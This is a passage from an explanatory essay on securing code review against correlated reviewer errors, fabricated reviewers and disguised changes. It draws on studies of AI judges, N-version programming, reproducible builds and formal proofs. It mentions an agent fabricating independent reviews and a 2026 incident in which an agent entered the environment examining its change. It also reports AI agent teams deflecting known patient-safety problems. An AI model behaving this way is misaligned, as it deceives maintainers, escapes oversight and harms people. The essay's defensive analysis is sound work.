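The reports alone can't reveal which kind of agreement they represent. Suppose a change is equally likely to be safe or harmful, each reviewer is right 70% of the time, and Ben and Carla both call it safe. If Carla copied Ben, her review adds nothing and the chance that the change is safe is 70%. If they judged independently, it is

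0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

The maintainer sees the same two reviews in both cases, so no way of combining them can distinguish the cases. The best compromise, about 77%, is off by about seven percentage points in either case. To do better, the maintainer needs other information, such as what each reviewer read.

A second reading of the same source may still catch a mistake in the first. But Bara points out that reports drawn only from one source can never contain more information than that source. Some of the malicious code in xz Utils appeared only in the release packages, so any number of people could have read the pull requests without seeing it.

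### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to language models. A small model read short memos about the revenue of companies that were fictional, so it could not have learned the figures in training. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth on an earlier figure. The model had to work out the total. The memos were also slightly wrong about the true revenue, as real documents often are.

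Bara then combined the estimates as if each were independent evidence and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is how often the range did contain the true revenue. The figures come from 300 fictional companies.

| Estimates combined | Separate memos behind them | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94.0% |
| 16 | 1 | 40.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 16 | 16 | 92.7% |

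With 32 readings of one memo, the range became very narrow and usually missed the correct value. The overconfidence almost disappeared with 16 memos, even though the same model read them all.

A method that took the shared memo into account did much better, but its coverage still fell as low as 85%. It assumed that the model's mistakes were independent on each reading, but the model tended to repeat them. The correlation between its reading errors on a single memo was 0.719 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Correcting for this brought coverage back to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test the correction after seeing the simpler method fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies.

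The figure of 0.719 leaves out the error in the memo itself, which every reading shares. That error accounted for about 2,519 of the 7,627 units of variance in an estimate, and reading errors for the other 5,108. The overall correlation was therefore

(2,519 + 0.719 × 5,108) / 7,627 ≈ 0.81.

Similar wording may not reliably show that reviews come from the same source. Bara tested software that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations. Changing only the style of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while increasing the number of real sources from one to four changed it by 0.04. When the wording was misleading, the software at any setting either merged at least 85% of the pairs from different sources or split at least 85% of the pairs from the same source. Bara made the wording misleading on purpose, so ordinary reviews may be easier to sort, but an agent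 fabricating independent reviewers can also write misleading explanations.

### The effective number of reviewers

If n reviewers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Statisticians have long used this formula for surveys, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. Five reviewers at ρ = 0.72 count as 5 / 3.88, or about 1.3. Twenty count as about 1.4, and no number of them can count as more than 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for panels of AI judges whose errors are all equally correlated.

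For a project that requires two approvals, the more useful figure is the chance that both reviewers miss the same bad change. If each misses it with probability m, the correlation between their misses is the chance that both miss, minus m², divided by m(1 − m). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.72, this is 0.04 + 0.115, or about 15.5%, compared with 4% for independent reviewers and 20% for one reviewer alone, so two honest reviewers with this correlation are not much better than one honest reviewer and one fabricated one.

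The value of 0.72 comes from one small model reading documents, not from anyone reviewing code. It also measures correlation in the size of numerical errors, and the correlation usually falls if one records only whether each reviewer was wrong. The 15.5% is therefore best read as an example of what strong correlation would do. With more than two reviewers, ρ alone doesn't determine the chance that all of them miss a change, because that also depends on how the misses cluster.

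### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

People who work separately also make similar mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

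In one experiment, students at two American universities wrote versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. The 27 finished programs each passed 200 acceptance tests, then ran on a million random test cases. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

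But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. The published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Drawing programs from two universities didn't prevent this, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both.

Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second explanation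 would be bad news for code review, because reviewers usually see a change after automated tests have caught the easy bugs.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately. They had acknowledged in the original paper that the experiment covered one small problem, that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and that the result did not mean extra versions were useless. Writing a program is also different from reviewing one, though a reviewer who believes that comparing cosines is safe will presumably approve code that does so.

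*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped a great deal. On average, single programs failed 387 times and groups of three failed 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

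The gain was smaller in a broader study of programs written by twelve models for 224 contest-style problems. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program has to accept, so an attacker would have good reason to hide a flaw there.

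### Correlated errors among AI judges

Research on language models as judges is closer to review, although most of it concerns text rather than code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them. Better models may therefore miss fewer bad changes but be less useful as checks on one another.

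Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families (groups of related models from one developer) whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% or so for independent judges. Groups of ten human judges were equivalent to roughly four to six independent ones.

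Correlations differ on other tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check product labels, and found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, although together they still did better than any single judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by older models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

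The experiment most like code review is in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). A model wrote 30 pieces of work, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. In one comparison, the same model reviewed the work in a fresh session and found 56 of the 150 errors, while a model from another company found 64. The two reviewers found 35 of the same errors and missed 65 of the same errors. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would have missed about 54 of the same errors. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the two reviewers' results.

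The table applies the two formulas to each measured correlation, with m = 0.2 for the last column.

| Whose errors | Task | Correlation (ρ) | Five reviewers count as | Two both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | Assumed | 0 | 5 | 4% |
| Human forecasters | Forecasting | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3.6 to 2.3 | 5.6% to 8.8% |
| Two models from different companies | Finding planted errors | 0.31 | 2.2 | 9.0% |
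| Models from different families | Checking product labels | 0.34 | 2.1 | 9.4% |
| Nine models from seven families | Comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.0 | 10.2% |
| Models from the same family | Checking product labels | 0.53 | 1.6 | 12.5% |
| One small model, repeatedly | Reading one memo | 0.72 | 1.3 | 15.5% |
| Models from three companies | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 | 16.3% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some correlations are based on the size of errors and others only on whether a judge was wrong. Still, every measured group of AI judges is far from independent. If code review resembles the middle rows, adding a second AI reviewer roughly halves the risk, while adding an independent one would cut it to a fifth.

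A low miss rate can matter more than independence. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on descriptions of computer circuits, and eleven missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. One such reviewer lets through fewer bad changes than two independent reviewers who each miss 20%, since together those two miss 4%. A majority vote among three models from different companies was no more accurate than the best single model. Most of the twelve models' errors were false alarms. They rejected correct circuits 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. These results are encouraging for catching honest mistakes, but code disguised to get past a reviewer is probably harder to judge.

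### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

So far, m has not depended on the number of reviewers. But people and agents may check less carefully when they expect somebody else to check too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. If sharing the work raised each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to about 45%, two independent reviewers would protect a project no better than one reviewer working alone, since 0.45² is about 0.2.

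*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in teams of Claude models. Either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

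With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other models, but only one and five points for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at three points, and the other models had differences of 12 to 17. A model's good behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

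Records of the sepsis runs suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they were less likely to notice that it would harm patients. Those that noticed were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to treat it as somebody else's job or explain it away. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

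Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers didn't reliably help, whether they gave each coder a reviewer, had coders review one another, or had the manager review everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either.

The size of the effect may not carry over to code review, because these agents were building a program together rather than deciding whether to accept a stranger's change. But code review can involve a similar division of work. When a large pull request touches several parts of a program, a project may ask the owner of each part to approve it. Each owner can review their own part properly without anyone checking what the parts do together.

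### What the remedies achieve

Using a different model for the second review is the easiest remedy, and it helps somewhat. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by another company's model found 57% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 43%. But two reviews by the other company's model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some or all of the benefit may have come from a stronger reviewer. Luck also matters, since the original model found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three attempts. On the code alone, the original model's reviews scored slightly better overall than those of any other model.

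The other measurements support the same conclusion but differ on how much using another model family helps. Programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed, while programs from one model achieved about a quarter. The product labels showed a clear difference between families, but Kohli found hardly any, and the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Varying the instructions seems to help less than varying the model. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written under different instructions failed together about as often as programs written under the same ones, even though one set of instructions asked for unconventional solutions. *SynthAVE* also reports that new instructions add little to a panel compared with a new family. Telling five copies of an agent to act as five different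 experts will therefore probably not produce five independent opinions. A human and a model might have less in common than two models, but Kohli treats the value of mixed panels as an open question.

Hiding earlier verdicts should stop Carla from simply following Ben. It is worth trying, since visible ratings influenced later ones in the endorsement experiments described earlier. There is little direct evidence from AI review. Song mentions a pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and only confirmed them, but it was a small part of an earlier report by the same author and doesn't show how much hiding the conclusions would have helped. Hiding everything could also make reviewers miss bugs, because a correct comment about one bug can help the next reviewer find another. A project could ask each reviewer to record a verdict before seeing the others, then let them discuss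 the change. This still wouldn't remove habits that the reviewers already share.

Diffusion of responsibility needs a different remedy. In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, the most reliable one was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, let it change any part, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, but it worked less well for one model on the news task. A project could name one reviewer who answers for the complete change. This would make it more likely that somebody examines the whole change, but it wouldn't make that reviewer's judgement independent of anyone else's.

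These experiments most strongly support giving reviewers separate evidence. Bara's 16 memos removed nearly all the overconfidence without any change of model, but the memos' errors were unrelated by design, and a project can't guarantee that for real evidence. In code review, one person could read the change while another examines the finished package or watches the program run. The slow logins that led to the discovery of the xz Utils backdoor were evidence from a running program.

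## Checks that do not depend on who the reviewer is

An anonymous report of the slow logins caused by the affected xz Utils release would have been as good as anyone else's, because anyone who had installed the release could have measured the delay. But nobody else can repeat the judgement behind Ben's approval of a change, so other people can only decide whether to trust it.

A project could therefore try to judge the change itself instead of counting its supporters. If fifty accounts say that a test passes, a maintainer can ignore them and run the test. For the problems it covers, a repeatable check brings m, the chance that a genuine reviewer misses a problem, close to zero. One honest person running the check is then enough, however many false accounts there are.

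When a check does not rely on the reviewer's identity, its value depends on how much it covers. Suppose Ana submits a function of about 40 lines that sorts a list of numbers faster than the existing one. The project could test the function, run it in isolation, rebuild the package that contains it, or ask for a proof that it sorts correctly.

### Tests and isolated runs

A test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, such as 1, 2, 3 for the list 3, 1, 2. Anyone can rerun it. But Ana must not be able to rig the result, and her pull request may edit the tests as well as the function. On GitHub, the workflow files that control automated testing are also in the repository, and GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to be especially alert to changes in them. It is safer to take the tests and workflows from the main branch and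 only the function from Ana. If she needs to change a test, somebody else has to approve the change, and the project again needs to know who that person is.

Even honest tests cover few of the possible inputs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a project that wrote stronger tests for a well-known set of programming tasks. The new tests rejected about one in five of the AI-written patches that had passed the old ones. A deliberate flaw can be triggered by far fewer inputs than an honest mistake. If Ana's function misbehaved only on lists that start with one particular 32-bit number, a million random tests would have a 0.02% chance of finding the flaw, and a 50% chance would take about three billion tests.

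The project can also run the change in an isolated environment, such as a disposable virtual machine with no passwords on it, and record what the code does. A sorting function has no reason to open a network connection, so if it does, the maintainer can reject the change without understanding the code. If nothing suspicious happens, the maintainer knows only how the code behaved on that machine on that day. The environment may need to be thrown away afterwards, since the agent in the July 2026 incident briefly got into the environment where someone was examining its change.

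AI reviewers seldom gather evidence by running code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built the CRBugBench benchmark and found that agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps. They spent most of the rest reading and searching. Running code revealed some bugs that other agents had missed. In one case, Claude Opus 5 installed the build tools and showed that the finished program lacked a file it needed.

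### Rebuilding the package

Most users install a finished package and never see the source code. A build is reproducible if the same source, built in the same defined environment, always produces a bit-for-bit identical package. As *Lila* (2026) explains, this lets outsiders check that a published package comes from its declared source. They can build the package on their own computers and compare the result with the published file.

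If they match, Ben knows that the package contains the sorting function that the project merged and that nobody added anything during the build. He still doesn't know whether the function is any good, because a rebuild also reproduces any backdoor in the source code. What he builds from matters too, because a rebuild from the tampered xz Utils release package would have matched.

In May 2026 Debian made reproducibility a condition for entering "testing", the version that becomes its next stable release. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. More than 98% of builds already passed, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. Gevers added in a follow-up message that developers can ask for an exception, so people still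 decide the difficult cases.

Elsewhere, the check often fails for reasons unrelated to tampering. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) reports that it succeeded for 25% to 80% of sampled packages, depending on the ecosystem. Many failures happened because nobody had recorded the exact versions of the build tools. A mismatch in such an ecosystem is weak evidence of tampering, but somebody still has to investigate it.

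Few users will rebuild their own software, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that they gain nothing unless independent parties rebuild it for them. Very few such parties exist. The developer kpcyrd has written an experimental tool, *repro-threshold*, that installs a package only if "at least X of my N trusted rebuilders" have reproduced it. Workshop notes from Reproducible Builds, *Collaborative Working Sessions*, suggest that five out of seven rebuilders may be good enough.

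Five rebuilders could be one company under five names, so the rule depends on distinct identities, as threshold signatures do. The tool lets users decide whom to trust. According to a message on the Reproducible Builds mailing list, the user must trust at least one of the N rebuilders.

Still, false identities do less damage here than in code review. If a user requires five confirmations and four come from an attacker, the check still works as long as the fifth rebuilder is honest, because comparing two files takes no skill. A fifth human reviewer would also have to notice the flaw. The main exception is an error that all the rebuilders share, such as one introduced by a compromised compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program).

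### Proofs that cover every input

A machine-checked proof can rule out Ana's rare flaw. She writes a specification, which states precisely what the function must do, and a proof that her code meets it for every possible list. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether they meant well.

The specification might require the output to be in increasing order. But *claimcheck* (2026) points out that a program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement too, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. Ana's specification therefore needs two conditions for every list x:

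1. The numbers in sort(x) are in increasing order, with repeats allowed.
2. Each number occurs in sort(x) exactly as often as in x.

Together these determine the output completely. They say nothing about how long the function takes, or whether it does anything besides return a list.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes the general problem that a checker may certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak, or reject a correct one if it is too strong. Fifty fabricated reviewers could praise a specification with only the first condition, and the proof would still succeed. Someone the project trusts must therefore approve the specification, though reading two conditions is much less work than reading 40 lines of code. To help with this, *claimcheck* proposes that one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compare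 the translation with the request. Both are AI reviewers, so they may share blind spots.

The method already works on real software. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker of that name, reports that an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent tried to break the result by running the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs, one in an unverified archive reader and one in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses.

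The checker can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed Lean apparently accepting a few nonsensical lines as a proof of a theorem whose genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. The false proof exploited a function whose compiled behavior differed from its logical definition. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was sound, but the false proof used an option that requires users to trust the compiler as well. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed this. The Lean team has since fixed the bug. Several people have written alternative kernels, so a project can check an important proof with more than one.

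### How much reviewers find

Most code has no formal specification, and people have to approve the specifications and tests that do exist. Reviewers' accuracy therefore still matters, and measurements of it have been discouraging.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) asked 150 developers to review a change with two planted vulnerabilities. Of those who received no special instructions, 3% found one and 21% found the other. At those rates, two independent reviewers would have a 6% chance of catching the harder flaw and a 38% chance of catching the easier one. Asking reviewers to focus on security made detection eight times as likely. If that figure refers to odds, as it presumably does, the instruction would raise a single reviewer's chance of catching the easier flaw from 21% to about 68%. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference.

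Reviewers do better on ordinary defects. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, most of which concerned quality rather than security. Starting from a GPT-4 review didn't change the median, and developers who were given one tended to look only at the places it flagged. A reviewer should probably read the AI's comments last.

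Four studies from late 2026 tested AI reviewers. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems, mostly built on older models, on known defects in Python projects. CRBugBench used bugs from 98 open-source projects. SecPRBench, the benchmark in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models the original changes that introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review patches that had passed their tests, though some of the patches were wrong.

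| Reviewers | What there was to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Developers without security instructions | Two planted vulnerabilities | 3% and 21% |
| Developers, with or without an AI review | Planted problems, mostly of quality | 50% (median) |
| Best systems in CR-Bench-v2 | 174 known defects | About 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 in CRBugBench | 1,000 known bugs | 71.9% |
| Eight models in SecPRBench | 265 real vulnerabilities | 32.5% to 78.1% |
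| Three Claude 5.5 models | 55 wrong patches that passed their tests | At most 55% |

The studies used different models and scoring rules, so the rows can't be used to rank the reviewers. AI reviewers are improving. Five months before Opus 5, Opus 4.6 found only 47.7% of the CRBugBench bugs. But performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the whole project.

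The last row may be too harsh, because even a test result sometimes needs a person's judgment. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may have checked something that the original request didn't require. Shen and colleagues also changed 11 of their 90 verdicts on patch correctness after rechecking them against written rules.

In 68% of the misses in SecPRBench, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but explained the problem incorrectly. A maintainer who fixed what the comment described would leave the vulnerability in place. The four best models each found about three in four vulnerabilities. If they had erred independently, together they would have missed about one of the 265, but all eight models missed the same 23.

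Human and AI reviewers seem less likely to miss the same bugs than two AI reviewers are. Human reviewers had caught half of the CRBugBench bugs before the merge and missed the other half. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the caught bugs and 64.2% of the missed ones, so humans and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.17 between human and AI misses, compared with 0.31 or more among the AI reviewers in the earlier measurements. The estimate is rough because the researchers chose the even split, but it is a good argument for having one human and one AI reviewer.

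Almost all of these flaws were accidents or simple ones planted on purpose. An attacker who disguises a flaw also writes the description of the change. In one CRBugBench task, every model accepted a faulty condition because of claims in the pull request and a code comment that it worked. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI agents should assist human reviewers but not decide what to merge, which seems right for changes from strangers.

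### Limiting the harm from a wrong approval

Some bad changes will get through review, so a project should also limit what they can do. A change can do harm even before it is approved, because automated tests run its code on machines that the project uses. Since April 2021, GitHub has held these tests for first-time contributors until someone with write access allows them, which gives a maintainer a chance to look at the change first. But an agent can soon stop being a first-time contributor, so a cautious project would hold the tests for all outsiders.

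A delay after approval gives other people time to object. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically approves low-risk changes but waits for a set period during which any human reviewer can still reject them. A staged release then limits how many users a fault can reach. If 1% of users get a new version on the first day, 10% on the second and everyone on the third, a fault that shows within a day affects only 1%. Debian's release stages kept the xz Utils backdoor out of its stable version. Stages work less well against a backdoor that does nothing until its owner uses it, unless someone examines the software in the meantime.

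Reverting a bad change quickly also helps, if each change is small and separate enough to undo on its own. But removing malicious code doesn't make a stolen password safe again, so the project has to replace any credentials the code could have reached.

Finally, a project can make one named person responsible for each merge. If Carla must approve changes to the sorting code, an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts, because none of them is Carla's. The project only has to identify one person, which is much easier than establishing that many accounts belong to different people. Debian similarly makes whoever uploads a package responsible for getting it through the checks into testing. But the check then depends on Carla, who may be careless, deceived or exhausted, as the xz Utils maintainer was. She needs a deputy, and someone else must be responsible for the changes she writes herself.

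### Where to spend human attention

All this still requires people to read, and the amount to read keeps growing. At Meta, the average change grew by 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, so each developer produced roughly three times as much code. Reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within a day. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that if a human must read every line, agents can produce no more than humans can read. In practice, people under that much pressure are likely to approve changes without reading them.

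The usual reply is to reserve human attention for the changes that need it. Meta's system does this for AI-written changes in three steps:

1. It accepts changes only from approved internal tools, and for many of these it also requires a clean record over the previous 60 days and sets a daily limit.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. If it is not confident or sees any sign of risk, the change goes to a human.

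By May 2026 the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes, including some written by people, and merged more than 331,000. Meta later reversed the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The system picks the safest changes, which makes these rates less impressive. Still, they show that a company can stop reading many routine changes without obvious harm.

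An open-source project can't simply copy this. Meta's system takes changes from its own staff and tools, and it excludes open-source code. Its risk model also predicts incidents, which are mostly accidents, whereas an attacker would try to make a malicious change look routine. Even for accidents, Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so nobody reads the other 40%.

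It is safer to sort strangers' changes by what they could affect than by how harmless they look. Under this rule, a human reviews any change that touches login code, build scripts, outside components, workflow files, tests or specifications. Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week for 300 changes, or one minute each. If 30 of them touch sensitive files, she can spend ten minutes on each of those and leave the other 270 to repeatable checks and a staged release. The CRBugBench study supports merging without human review only for narrow changes with little at stake, so some of the 270 will have to wait for human review.

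*Intent Formalization* (2026) calls formal specifications the only scalable check once people stop reviewing code. That claim is too strong because tests also scale, but specifications do reduce how much a person has to read. If the project already specifies both conditions for sorting and Ana's proof passes, the maintainer can reasonably skip most of her 40 lines and check only that the function is fast enough and does nothing besides sort. If the same pull request deletes the second condition, the maintainer should read that change first.
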